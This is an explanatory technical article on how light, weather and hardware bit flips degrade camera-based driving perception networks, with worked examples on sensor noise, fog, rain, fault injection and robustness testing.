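# Camera-based driving perception under changing light, weather and hardware faults

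## What does a camera-based driving network do, and what can disturb it?

Cars that steer themselves, with or without a driver's supervision, need a constantly updated description of the road, including where the lane runs, where other vehicles and pedestrians are, and which surface is free. In a camera-based car, this description comes from a perception network, a neural network that turns camera images into outputs such as lane lines and boxes around objects. Bad conditions can disrupt it, where "condition" means the light and weather in which the camera takes its image. Examples are night, low sun, rain and fog. Hardware faults can also disrupt it, from a cracked lens to a single changed bit in a memory chip.

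In July 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, was investigating nine low-visibility crashes, one of them fatal, in which Tesla's camera-only driving system was switched on. Glare, fog or airborne dust had degraded the cameras' view, according to *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a summary by the Chinese outlet 快科技 of reporting by the news site Electrek. A flipped bit leaves investigators much less evidence than poor visibility does, because a restart can erase it. Researchers therefore study hardware faults mostly by fault injection, in which they deliberately put faults into a system and observe the effects.

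### One image, from lens to steering wheel

The lens focuses light onto an image sensor, a grid of cells that each turn light into a number. In most colour cameras every cell sits behind a red, green or blue filter, so the raw output is a mosaic with one colour per pixel. An image signal processor then fills in the missing colours (demosaicing), adjusts white balance and colour, compresses the brightness range, removes noise and sharpens. *FreqAdapt* (2026) describes this chain as typical and notes that errors accumulate along it. The chain is designed for human viewers, and *Learning to Sense for Driving* (2025) adds that it discards information a network could use. Darkness, glare, rain and fog degrade the image at this early stage, before it reaches the network.

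*Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems* (Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2026) documents every step of a system that engineers at the Politecnico di Torino built in a driving simulator, so that system is our example for the rest of the route. One forward camera delivers 20 images a second at 1,280 × 720 pixels, so at 60 km/h the car travels about 83 centimetres between images. Each image goes to YOLOP, an open perception network whose lane output gives the probability that each pixel belongs to a lane line.

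To steer from a map of lane pixels, the software must first find the lane centre. It cuts out a trapezoid of road ahead of the car, warps it into a bird's-eye view and counts the lane pixels in each column. The peaks mark where the left and right lines begin. The software then follows each line upward with a series of small windows, centring each one on the mean position of the pixels in the window below. It fits a second-order polynomial to the pixels collected for each line and calculates the lane centre from the two curves. A fixed factor converts pixels to metres.

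The controller needs one number from all this: the lane centre offset, the sideways distance between the car's own axis and the lane centre at a point ahead. The steering wheel angle is

angle = −arctan(offset / look-ahead distance) × steering ratio,

where the steering ratio says how much further the steering wheel turns than the road wheels. With an offset of 0.5 m at a look-ahead distance of 10 m, the road wheels turn by about 2.9 degrees. At a ratio of 15 (both figures are only illustrations) the steering wheel turns by 43. The car moves, and the camera takes the next image from a slightly different place. A test that includes this feedback is a closed-loop test. An error in one image can grow there, because it changes the images that follow, or die out, because the controller corrects it.

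Production cars are usually more complicated. *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception* (2026) describes a modular design in which several networks run side by side, a fusion stage merges their results, and a planner computes a trajectory. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that the industry is replacing separate modules with end-to-end models, which are trained around the final driving behaviour. One reason, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), is that a perception module can improve on its own scores without helping the planner much. For end-to-end systems, it makes more sense to score the car's path than the predicted lane lines. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* (2026) does this by connecting the driving network of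 openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, to a simulator and recording collisions and lane departures.

### Three tasks and how to score them

Object detection puts a rectangle around each vehicle or pedestrian, with a class label and a confidence value. Segmentation assigns every pixel to a category, such as drivable road or background. Lane finding locates the painted lines. Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, sort lane-finding methods into four families: classifying every pixel, picking one pixel per image row for each line, fitting a curve directly, or shifting a set of predefined straight lines sideways. *YOLOP* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2021) presents a network that does all three tasks at once and finds lanes by classifying every pixel. The network has a shared encoder, which extracts features from the image, and three separate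 output sections, called heads. A fault in the encoder can therefore affect every output, while a fault in the detection head cannot affect the lane lines.

Precision is the share of the network's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. If ten pedestrians are in view and the network draws eight boxes, six of them on pedestrians, precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and recall is 6/10 = 0.6.

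A predicted box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box reaches a threshold, commonly 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For segmentation, it is calculated from pixel counts for each class, as true positives / (true positives + false positives + false negatives). If 120 of an image's 10,000 pixels are lane line, and the network marks 100 pixels as lane, 80 of them correctly, the lane IoU is 80/(80 + 20 + 40) = 0.57. The background IoU is 0.99, which raises the mean over both classes to 0.78.

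Mean average precision, or mAP, summarises detection over all confidence levels. The procedure ranks all boxes of one class by confidence, computes precision and recall after each box, and takes the area under the precision-recall curve. The mAP is the mean of these areas over all classes. For example, if there are three real cars and the ranked boxes are a hit, a false alarm and a hit, the network has missed the third car. Precision is 1 up to a recall of one third, then 2/3 up to a recall of two thirds, then zero. The area is 1/3 + 2/9 = 0.56. If the same network reaches 0.80 on pedestrians, its mAP over the two classes is 0.68.

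If a fault now adds ten phantom cars at very low confidence, they join the bottom of the list. The area stays at 0.56 and the mAP does not change, although precision falls from 2/3 to 2/13. *Hardware faults that matter* (Qutub, Geissler and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this effect with simulated data, and also shows that a few phantoms at high confidence can lower the score sharply. The paper concludes that mAP is a poor gauge of fault damage, which follows from how the score works and does not depend on the choice of network.

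Lane scores have a similar weakness. The widely used TuSimple benchmark accepts a lane point that lies within 20 pixels of the truth, whether the point is near or far, in the car's own lane or the next one. Sato and Chen show road scenes with a deliberately misleading patch on the asphalt. In these scenes, the network SCNN scores higher on accuracy than PolyLaneNet, but PolyLaneNet keeps the car closer to the lane centre. They propose instead measuring the car's largest sideways deviation from the lane centre in a closed loop.

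Measuring an error in metres also makes it possible to judge how much is tolerable. *LSM* (2024) points out that this depends on the widths of the lane and the vehicle. A car 1.9 m wide in a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m to spare on each side. If the network detects the left line 1.7 m from the car's axis and the right line 1.9 m from it, the estimated lane centre is 0.1 m to the right of the axis. *EPSM* (2025) bases a safety score on the mean deviation along the detected lane, so small errors near the car and large errors far ahead both count.

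### What a flipped bit changes

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes on the results, called activations. The weights are set during training and stay in memory unchanged from image to image, while the activations are computed anew for each image. YOLOP has about 7.94 million weights. At 32 bits each, a common format, they take up about 254 million bits, any of which can flip. The effect depends heavily on which bit flips. In a weight of 0.5, flipping the last bit changes the value by less than a ten-millionth, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns the weight into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

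A soft error is a temporary fault of this kind, which leaves the hardware intact. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on large computing systems, lists cosmic radiation, shrinking transistors and low operating voltage as causes. A stuck-at fault is permanent and holds a bit at 0 or 1 whatever the software writes there. A temporary flip in an activation is gone with the next image, but one in a weight stays until something rewrites the weight. Qutub and colleagues remove their temporary faults after a single image. Hegde and colleagues also call their faults soft errors, but leave each flipped weight in place for a whole simulated drive of 23 seconds, or 460 images.

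The two fault types also give different percentages because a flip always changes the stored weight, while a stuck-at fault changes nothing if the bit already has that value. Each bit of a fixed weight can be stuck at 0 or at 1, and one of these matches its existing value, so exactly half of all possible stuck-at faults in the weights are harmless. A failure rate per injected stuck-at fault therefore cannot be compared directly with a failure rate per injected flip.

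### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, sets out the 2004 version of the standard vocabulary, which distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause, such as a flipped bit. An error is the resulting incorrect part of the system's state, such as a false activation. A failure occurs when the system's service departs from correct service. A "soft error" is really a fault under these definitions, but the name is still used. The chain from fault to failure repeats at each level, so a misplaced lane centre is a failure of the network and an external fault for the controller that receives it.

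Many faults never make the output wrong. A fault can lie dormant until a particular input or environmental condition activates it. For example, a corrupted weight has no effect while the activation it multiplies is zero. Later steps can also overwrite an error or never use it. A fault that leaves the output unchanged is masked. A wrong output that triggers no alarm is silent data corruption, which *LLM-PRISM* (2026) traces to temporary, intermittent and permanent faults. A crash is noticeable, and a simple check can detect an output of infinity or "not a number".

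Whether a fault is masked depends on which output is measured. Hegde and colleagues found that no flip in YOLOP's layers 15 to 33 moved the lane centre, which they attribute partly to some of these layers serving object detection and the drivable area. The same flips might well have made the network miss a pedestrian, which a lane-keeping test would not show.

Bad conditions affect driving through a parallel chain of events, which has its own terms. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) takes this chain from ISO 21448, the safety standard for systems in which nothing is broken. A triggering condition, such as an unfamiliar road sign, activates a weakness that the network has had since training. The network's output becomes inadequate, and the vehicle may behave dangerously. Hardware faults fall under a different standard, ISO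 26262. The division is sensible for organising engineering work, but both standards apply to a car driving in the rain with a corrupted network weight.

### Right, or merely unchanged?

Experiments on light and weather conditions usually test whether the network's output is correct by comparing it with the truth, which people have marked in the image or a simulator supplies. Experiments on faults usually compare the output with that of a fault-free run of the same test, which many papers call the golden run, to see whether the fault changed anything. In *Pros and Cons of Fault Injection Approaches for the Reliability Assessment*, Ruospo, Matana Luza and colleagues treat comparison with a fault-free run as part of the definition of fault injection, whether the fault goes into weights, neurons, input images or the hardware itself.

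The two comparisons can disagree. Suppose that in heavy rain the lane centre is truly 0.1 m to the right of the car's axis, but the fault-free network puts it at 0.3 m. A fault that leaves the output at 0.3 m is masked, even though the output is wrong. A fault that shifts the output to 0.12 m counts as silent data corruption, even though it brings the output closer to the true position.

The three studies below also differ in how large a change must be to count, so their percentages do not measure the same thing. In their first screening, Hegde and colleagues count any variation in the chosen driving measures as a corruption. Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, run each image once without a fault and once for every injected stuck-at fault. They call a deviation "safe" if the same objects remain and the box of the top-ranked one has moved by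 less than 5%. Qutub and colleagues count an image as corrupted when its number of missed or phantom objects changes, so they do not count a fault that deletes one phantom and creates another.

When conditions vary, each one also needs its own fault-free run as a baseline. In one of Hegde and colleagues' scenarios, another car cuts into the lane ahead, and the largest steering wheel angle without any fault is 0.08 radians in daylight, 0.05 at night and 0.17 in rain. Anyone who compared a faulty run in rain with the daylight baseline would attribute the rain's effect to the fault. Separate baselines solve this problem but create a smaller one, because the threshold for a critical effect then changes with the conditions. The study sets it at 1.5 times the baseline, which is 0.12 radians in daylight, 0.075 at night and about 0.26 in rain.

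### Do the disturbances add?

Disturbances can coincide. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of sensor faults, puts combinations in their own category, "synergistic", and gives condensation on a broken lens as an example. The effects of two disturbances may simply add, or one disturbance may change the effect of the other. Finding out which requires four measurements: daylight without the fault, daylight with it, rain without it, and rain with it. Suppose the first three give lane centre errors of 0.02 m, 0.05 m and 0.10 m. If the effects add, the fourth should be 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.13 m. A measured 0.60 m would mean that rain had made the fault far more harmful, and 0.10 m would mean that rain had hidden the fault's effect. If engineers can assume that the effects add, they can test weather and hardware separately and sum the results. Otherwise, they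 also have to test faults that seemed harmless in daylight at night and in rain.

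## How do darkness, glare, rain and fog change the image?

During an exposure, photons free electrons in the camera's sensor, and the electronics then read out how many electrons each pixel has collected. Darkness lowers this count, glare drives it to its maximum, and fog adds light that did not come from the object in view. Rain affects the image differently depending on whether the water is in the air, on the glass or on the road.

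### Darkness

Photons arrive at random moments, so two exposures of the same unchanging scene give slightly different counts. If a pixel collects S electrons on average, this randomness (shot noise) has a standard deviation of √S. Reading out the pixel adds an error of its own, the read noise r, which is the same in light and dark. Independent errors add as squares, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

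SNR = S / √(S + r²).

With a read noise of 3 electrons, a pixel that collects 10,000 electrons has a signal-to-noise ratio of 10,000/√10,009, or about 100. A pixel that collects 100 electrons has a ratio of 100/√109, or about 9.6. Below 9 electrons, the square of the read noise, read noise exceeds shot noise and the ratio falls almost in proportion to the light.

Large parts of a night scene come close to that limit. Liu, Shah and Wandell (2024) estimate in *ISETHDR* that pixels 1 to 3 micrometres wide collect only a few dozen photons from these areas in a 16-millisecond exposure. Even if every photon freed an electron, 30 photons would give a signal-to-noise ratio of 4.8.

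Suppose a pedestrian's coat reflects 10% less light than the background. At 10,000 electrons per pixel, the coat and background differ by 1,000 electrons, which is ten times the noise. At 100 electrons per pixel, they differ by 10, which is about equal to the noise in a single pixel. The coat can still stand out if it covers many pixels, because averaging over 100 pixels cuts the noise to a tenth. Nearby pedestrians therefore stay visible longer than distant ones as the light fades.

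Heat adds a third source of noise. *Optimizing Camera Exposure Time for Automotive Applications* (Lin, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) explains that thermal energy frees electrons even where no light falls. This dark noise grows with exposure time and doubles with every 8 °C of warming, so a sensor 24 °C warmer has eight times as much.

The obvious remedy for darkness is a longer exposure. Four times the exposure collects four times the electrons and, where shot noise dominates, doubles the ratio. It also quadruples the motion blur:

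blur in pixels = speed × exposure time × (object's length in pixels / its length in metres).

In an example from Lin and colleagues, a car 4.9 m long crosses the camera's view at 50 km/h during a 30-millisecond exposure. It travels 0.41 m in that time, which smears it over about 10 pixels if it is 116 pixels long in the image. Their example camera has 41 pixels per degree of view, so if the car carrying it turns at 10 degrees per second, the whole image smears by about 12 pixels in the same exposure.

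Lin and colleagues tested the trade-off between gathering light and avoiding motion blur on simulated grey-scale images of a stop sign, using the object detector YOLOv5m. The detector found a sign 100 pixels wide at an exposure of 1 ms, but needed 5 ms for a sign 32 pixels wide. When the sign moved at 200 pixels per second, the longest exposure that allowed reliable detection fell from 75 to 20 ms for the small sign, but only from 84 to 78 ms for the large one. In 20 ms the small sign moves 4 pixels, an eighth of its width. These limits depend on the simulated brightness and the detector, but blur should impair detection of small objects first with any detector, because the same blur covers a larger part of them.

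Higher gain amplifies the signal after the exposure, so it avoids the blur but collects no more light. The pixel with 100 electrons has a total noise of 10.4. Eightfold gain raises these figures to 800 and 84, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays at 9.6. The image looks brighter, but the grain is also easier to see. Gain only reduces the effect of errors introduced after the amplifier, such as rounding to whole digital steps.

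At night, a vehicle's lamps are often the only part of it visible to a camera. *Patterns of Vehicle Lights* (2023) notes that software must then infer the vehicle's position from its headlights or taillights. The software must also tell these apart from street lamps and bright signs.

### Glare, low sun and tunnel exits

A sensor's dynamic range is the ratio between the largest signal it can record and the smallest one that stands out from the noise. A pixel that holds at most 10,000 electrons and has a read noise of 3 electrons covers a range of about 3,300 to 1. Liu and colleagues report that headlamps, street lamps and traffic lights at night can be 100,000 times as bright as nearby dark areas. If the exposure is short enough to keep such a lamp just below 10,000 electrons, the dark areas receive about 0.1 electron per pixel, well below the read noise. A longer exposure that records the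 dark areas saturates the pixels around the lamp. Those pixels all come out equally white, and later processing cannot restore the lost detail.

The colour channels saturate at different light levels. *ILLRAW* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that green pixels tend to saturate first in bright areas, where red pixels still record the outlines of objects. An overexposed red taillight can similarly turn white in the middle, because its red pixels saturate first and the green and blue values then rise to match them.

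Automatic exposure determines which part of the scene fits into the sensor's range. Conventional methods derive a single setting from the statistics of the whole image, as *Pixel-wise Exposure for Highly Robust In-Vehicle Remote-PPG* (2026) describes. *Optimize-at-Capture* (2026) gives an example from a camera filming a car's occupants. The dark roof and rear seats filled most of the picture and the exposure control targeted a medium grey overall, so the face came out white. A road camera has the same problem in a tunnel, where dark walls fill most of the image and the bright exit is only a small patch. A low sun in view can cause the opposite error and make the road too dark.

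Exposure control also lags, because it has to measure one image before it can correct a later one. Suppose daylight at a tunnel exit is 1,000 times as bright as the light inside, and the control can at most halve the exposure from one image to the next. It then needs ten images to adjust. At 20 images a second, this takes half a second, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 14 m with a partly or wholly white image.

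Some car cameras reduce the problem in the sensor. Liu and colleagues simulated a split-pixel design, in which every pixel has a large light detector and a small one with a hundredth of its sensitivity. The camera uses the small detector where the large one saturates. In a simulated tunnel, this preserved contrast both inside and at the exit. However, switching detectors makes the signal noisier. When the large detector is full at 10,000 electrons, the small one holds only 100, so at equal read noise the signal-to-noise ratio drops from 100 to 9.6. Over the whole simulated dataset, the design hardly helped an object detector, whose score stayed at 0.39 for cars and rose from 0.224 to 0.244 for people. Liu and colleagues argue, plausibly, that such averages hide the gain in the few scenes that need the design, but they support this with selected scenes and not with a separate score for tunnels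 and glare.

Another approach is to take two images at different exposures without merging them. The stereo camera in *Robust and Accurate Object Velocity Detection by Stereo Camera for Autonomous Driving* (2020) uses a long exposure for objects and lanes and a short one for lamps and traffic signs. Merging the two images would have compressed the brightness range and lost information.

Bright lamps also damage parts of the image that they do not cover, through lens flare, which is light that strays inside the lens. Some of this light scatters at the edge of the aperture or on dust and scratches, forming a glow or streaks around the lamp. Some bounces between glass surfaces and forms separate ghost images. When the camera moves, scattered flare stays with the lamp while the ghosts move in the opposite direction, as *Flare7K* (2022) describes. Modern coatings reflect less than 1% of the light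 at each surface, and a ghost needs two reflections, so Liu and colleagues put its brightness below a ten-thousandth of the lamp's. If the lamp is 100,000 times as bright as the road beside it, a ghost near that limit is ten times as bright as the road. By day, the bright background hides the same ghost.

Headlights limit how far a longer exposure can help. Liu and colleagues compared real and simulated night images with exposures from 5 to 40 ms. A cyclist and a motorcyclist became more visible as exposure increased, until flare from the headlights behind them spread and covered much of both. Flare can also make a detector miss objects or report ones that are not there. In examples from *Improving Lens Flare Removal with General Purpose Pipeline* (2023), a streak hid a motorcycle from a detector, and the detector mistook ghost reflections for a car and a traffic light. *PaniCar* (2025) studied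 the flashing lights of emergency vehicles, whose flare changes with the flash pattern. Adding a tracker, which links detections from image to image, did not solve the problem.

LED lamps cause another error because many switch on and off rapidly to control their brightness. People see a steady light above about 90 flashes a second, but a camera with a short exposure can miss the flashes. For example, suppose a traffic light flashes 100 times a second for 1 ms each time, and a camera exposes for 2 ms in bright sun. The exposure overlaps a flash only if it starts within a 3 ms window of each 10 ms cycle. At random timing, the lamp therefore appears dark in 70% of the images.

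Flicker often follows a regular pattern. In *An analytic-numerical image flicker study to test novel flicker metrics*, Wittpahl, Deegan and colleagues (2021) analyse a camera that takes 30 images a second. A lamp that flashes 180 times a second looks steady to it, because exactly six cycles pass between images. At 180.5 flashes a second, the lamp appears to brighten and dim once every two seconds. At 181.5, it would do so 90 times a minute, a rate typical of a turn signal. To catch at least one flash from a lamp flashing 90 times a second, the camera must expose for 11 ms, which can saturate the image in sunlight. Jamdar (2026), in *ISET-LFM*, notes that split pixels help here too but increase motion blur. A standard for car cameras from the engineering association IEEE (2025) covers noise, dynamic range, flare and flicker together, which makes sense because a remedy for one often worsens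 another.

### Fog

Fog consists of tiny droplets that scatter light. To see what they do to a pixel, divide the line of sight between the camera and an object at distance d into thin slices. Each slice of thickness ds scatters a fraction β ds of the passing light out of the beam, where the attenuation coefficient β measures the density of the fog. Losing the same fraction in every slice means exponential decay, so the share of the object's light that reaches the camera is

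t = exp(−βd).

The slices also scatter daylight into the camera. If the surrounding light has brightness A, a slice at distance s sends βA ds towards the camera, and a share exp(−βs) of that arrives. Adding up all slices from 0 to d gives A(1 − exp(−βd)), which is A(1 − t). With J as the object's brightness in clear air, the pixel records

I = J t + A(1 − t).

*DehazeNeRF* (2023) derives the formula this way, explicitly assuming that light scatters only once, that the droplets absorb almost none of it, and that both the fog and the surrounding light are uniform.

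Visibility is the distance at which t has fallen to 0.05. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) shows that this distance is ln(20)/β, or about 3/β. Fog officially begins when visibility drops below 1 km, where β is 0.003 per metre. The synthetic driving dataset *FogDrive* (2026) has three fog levels, with visibilities of about 165 m, 100 m (where β is 0.03 per metre) and 50 m.

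The term A(1 − t) is the same for two points at the same distance, so it cancels when one brightness is subtracted from the other, and the difference between them is multiplied by t. At a visibility of 100 m, an object keeps 47% of its contrast at 25 m (exp(−0.75)) and 22% at 50 m (exp(−1.5)). For example, if a white car of brightness 200 is in front of asphalt of brightness 60, both about 50 m away, and the surrounding light is 220, the car appears in the image at about 216 and the asphalt at 184. The difference between them falls from 140 to 31, and both look pale grey.

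Software can restore this contrast by multiplying it by 4.5, but this also multiplies the noise by 4.5, including the shot noise that the scattered light adds. Contrast also falls with distance, from 74% of its original value at 10 m, a typical look-ahead distance for steering, to only 5% at 100 m. A network may therefore find the lane lines near the car but miss the bend ahead or a stationary vehicle in it.

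The formula needs a correction at night. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017), which applied it to driving images, notes that a constant A is generally valid only by day. After dark, light comes from individual lamps, and *AutoWeather4D* (2026) adds up the scattered light from each one. Fog droplets scatter light mostly forwards. With the scattering parameter used in that model, they send about 260 times as much light straight ahead as sideways. An oncoming headlamp points at the camera, so it gets a large, bright halo. The halo can hide a vehicle beside the headlamp even at a distance where the vehicle would be visible in daytime fog.

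### Rain

A falling raindrop works like a small lens. According to *Single Image Deraining* (2019), its appearance comes mainly from light that it refracts from the surroundings. This often includes the sky, which makes the drop brighter than the road scene behind it. During the exposure the drop falls past many pixels and draws a streak. If it covers a pixel for a time τ out of an exposure time T, and R and B are the brightness of the drop and of the background, the pixel changes by

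(τ / T) × (R − B).

*Removing rain streaks by a linear model* (2018) puts τ, the time a drop covers a pixel, at 1.2 ms at most. A drop of brightness 200 in front of a background of 50 therefore brightens a pixel by up to 6 at an exposure of 30 ms, 18 at 10 ms and 90 at 2 ms. Longer exposures make streaks longer and fainter. Streaks vanish against a sky as bright as the drops. Artificial rain added to driving images has to match the camera's exposure time, and *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020) corrects each streak for this. Drops too far away to form separate streaks merge into a veil that behaves much like fog.

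Drops on the lens or windscreen are usually a bigger problem than falling rain because they stay in place. The camera focuses on the road, so a drop a few centimetres away becomes a blurred disc. *M2GAN* (2021) describes how objects seen through such a drop look larger and rounder, with contours that are hard to recognise. A drop in front of a lane line can make the line look bent or broken while the rest of the image stays sharp. The wiper clears the drops but also crosses the camera's view.

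Spray, the water that tyres throw up from the road, hides the lower part of the vehicle ahead and can cover the camera's whole view during overtaking. *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021) reports that such a blockage can last up to four seconds. In that time, a camera recording 20 images a second takes 80 images, and a car at 100 km/h travels 111 m. The paper also found missed objects, phantom objects and bounding boxes of the wrong size in spray.

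Finally, a wet road reflects light like a mirror. Dry asphalt scatters headlight beams in all directions, including back to the car. A film of water reflects much of that light forwards, so the road and its markings look darker at night. Other lights appear in the surface as long bright bands. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) describes how reflected sunlight can hide lane markings completely, and how white and yellow street lamps produce reflections in the colours of real markings. In a rainy night scene in *A Robust Lane Detection Associated with Quaternion Hardy Filter* (2021), an older lane-finding method detected the reflected light of cars as a lane line.

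How long a disturbance lasts matters as much as its size, because software can compare successive images. Noise and rain streaks change from one image to the next, so they tend to average out over several images if the software also corrects for the car's motion. Averaging doesn't help with a drop that stays in place, and a reflection that moves smoothly with the car can look even more like a real object over time.

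| Disturbance | Part of the image | From one image to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Whole image, worst in dark areas | New random pattern |
| Motion blur | Moving objects, or the whole image when the car turns | Changes gradually with the motion |
| Saturation and flare | Around bright lights, with ghosts elsewhere | Moves with the lights and the camera |
| Wrong exposure | Whole image | Fades as the control adapts |
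| LED flicker | Lamps and illuminated signs | Can switch on and off |
| Fog | Whole image, worst at a distance | Nearly constant |
| Rain streaks | Many thin local lines | New lines |
| Drops on the glass | Local patches | Stay until wind or wiper moves them |
| Spray | Around other vehicles, at times the whole view | Drifts, and can last for seconds |
| Wet-road reflections | Road surface | Move with the car and the lights |

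### Edges, texture, colour and small objects

Many filters in the first layers of a perception network respond to differences between neighbouring pixels. The simplest subtracts one pixel from the next, so a sharp edge with a step of 100 grey levels gives a response of 100. Fog that leaves 22% of the contrast reduces this to 22. Blur that spreads the step over 10 pixels reduces it to 10 at each pixel. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 per pixel produces responses of about 14 (10 × √2) even where there is no edge, so the foggy edge would barely stand out from the noise and the blurred edge would not. Real networks use larger filters that average away some of the noise, but they cannot recover a difference that has become too small.

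Glare and rain weaken real edges and also add false ones. A patch saturated by glare has no edges inside it and a strong false edge around it. Rain streaks add thin lines, and reflections add long lines that run towards the car, as lane markings do. These false edges are harder to handle than missing detail because they resemble the features the network has learned to detect.

Texture, such as the grain of asphalt or the folds of clothing, consists of small differences between nearby pixels, so noise soon hides it and blur smooths it away. Colour becomes less accurate because the camera calculates it from separate red, green and blue readings, each with its own noise. Fog shifts all colours towards the colour of the surrounding light, and coloured street lighting also changes them.

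Small, distant objects cover the fewest pixels. At 41 pixels per degree, a lane line 15 cm wide covers 7 pixels across at 50 m, and a pedestrian 50 cm wide covers 12 at 100 m. If the camera had 1,280 pixels across the same field of view, instead of the 4,096 in Lin and colleagues' example, the line would cover 2 pixels and the pedestrian 4. A blur of 10 pixels at the higher resolution, or 3 at the lower, would be wider than the lane line itself. Fog also degrades these objects the most because they are far away.

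### Processing for human eyes

Engineers usually tune the image signal processor by eye, but some of its steps also help a neural network. A sensor's output rises in proportion to the light, which crowds the dark parts of a scene into a few values. Gamma correction spreads them out by raising each pixel's fraction of full brightness to a power of about 0.45. A pixel at 1% moves to about 13%, or from level 3 to level 32 on the common scale of 0 to 255. Wang and colleagues note that gamma correction improves detection with ordinary networks, although their own network takes raw sensor data.

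A common denoising method, the bilateral filter, averages neighbouring pixels unless they differ so much that an edge probably lies between them. In the dark, a weak edge and a noise spike look alike, so the filter can remove a distant pedestrian along with the noise. Sharpening subtracts a blurred copy of the image from the original to isolate fine detail, then amplifies that detail and adds it back. This strengthens edges but also any noise above the filter's threshold. Local contrast enhancement, which stretches the brightness range separately in each part of the image, can bring out a car in shadow but amplifies noise in plain areas.

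Molloy, Deegan and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of ISP Tuning on Object Detection*, varied eight processing steps on 580 raw images and ran 14 pretrained detectors on the results. Contrast had the largest effect, followed by sharpening, denoising and gamma, and small objects were affected most. Stronger denoising increased the detection score that Faster R-CNN lost to missed objects from 24.7 to 39.7 points, yet the detector's average confidence also rose. Molloy and colleagues suspect that it had stopped detecting the difficult objects, which left the easy ones in the average. A system that judged images by its own confidence would have rated the worse images as better. All the images were taken in daylight and had little noise to remove, so the experiment shows the harm strong denoising can do but not how much it helps at night.

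Vijayakumar, Brophy and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Pipeline*, compared 21 processing settings using night images and retrained four detectors for each setting. After retraining, gamma and gain made almost no difference, so much of the harm from an unusual gamma setting seems to come from a mismatch with the training images. Colour saturation, a minor factor in the daylight test, mattered most. The effect of processing also varied by detector. Between the best and worst settings, YOLOv8m lost 26.2 points and Faster R-CNN only 2.2.

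Detectors that find and classify objects in a single pass did as well on raw sensor data, without any of this processing, as on images processed with the default settings. Detection at night therefore does not require processing for human viewers, and leaving it out saves computing time. Detection still became worse the further away the objects were, on raw data and with every processing setting.

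## How are test scenarios built?

To test a perception network in rain, engineers need images of rain, a record of what was on the road, and a measure of how hard it was raining. To test a hardware fault as well, they have to repeat the scene without the fault. Real roads, altered images, simulators and test tracks each meet some of these requirements.

### Recorded drives and filters

Recordings of real drives capture real weather through a real lens and sensor. However, engineers cannot control the weather, and a dry drive and a wet drive along the same road also differ in traffic and daylight. If the network misses more pedestrians on the wet drive, rain may be the cause, or the pedestrians may have been further away. People also have to mark the objects in the images by hand, which is hardest where fog or darkness hides them. A recording cannot respond to steering, so it cannot show whether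 an error would have taken the car out of its lane. It does allow a fair comparison between a faulty and a fault-free network, because both can process the same images.

Software filters add fog, rain or darkness to a clear image without changing the scene, so the object labels stay valid. The better fog filters calculate the fog at each pixel from the distance to that point in the scene, while simpler ones add haze without using distances. Most filters start from an image that the camera has already processed, so they don't reproduce the effects of low light on the sensor.

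Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues brought this approach to driving in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019). They applied 15 kinds of corruption, including fog, snow, blur and noise, at five fixed levels each, and averaged a detector's score over all 75 settings. The average makes detectors easy to rank, but fixed levels cannot show how much fog a detector tolerates before it fails, as Pettersen and Zhu point out in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026). Newer tests replace these arbitrary levels. Some tie severity to a physical quantity, as the FogDrive dataset does with visibility in metres, and others raise it in small steps until the system fails.

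### Raising the weather until detection fails

Pettersen and Zhu's own method takes small steps. For a clear image x and a detector M, the first failure coefficient is

FFC(x, M) = the smallest strength i at which M's result for the altered image differs from its result for x,

where i runs from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the filter's maximum). A result differs if the object's class changes or if the new box overlaps the old one too little. The average first failure coefficient is the mean over all images. If three images first fail at 0.30, 0.55 and 0.95, the average is 0.60.

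The experiment used 100 images, 60 from dashcams and 40 from COCO, a general photo collection. Automold, an open software library that draws weather onto road images, applied seven effects in steps of 0.025. Pettersen and Zhu tested four pretrained detectors and obtained these averages:

| Effect | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.700 | 0.611 | 0.590 | 0.542 |
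| Rain | 0.621 | 0.402 | 0.394 | 0.404 |
| Snow | 0.365 | 0.151 | 0.193 | 0.125 |
| Shadow | 0.512 | 0.195 | 0.202 | 0.104 |
| Sun flare | 0.844 | 0.527 | 0.504 | 0.545 |
| Brightening | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.165 |
| Darkening | 0.988 | 0.905 | 0.886 | 0.885 |
| All seven | 0.719 | 0.435 | 0.430 | 0.396 |

Faster R-CNN does best under every effect, and the newer YOLO version barely improves on the older one. Pettersen and Zhu take Faster R-CNN's average failure point in fog, a score of 0.70, as the limit above which one should expect it to fail. This average is a poor safety limit because the failure points vary between images, with a standard deviation of 0.18. If they follow a bell curve, the detector fails on half of the images before 0.70 and on about one in six before 0.52. A safe limit would have to be based on the earliest failures.

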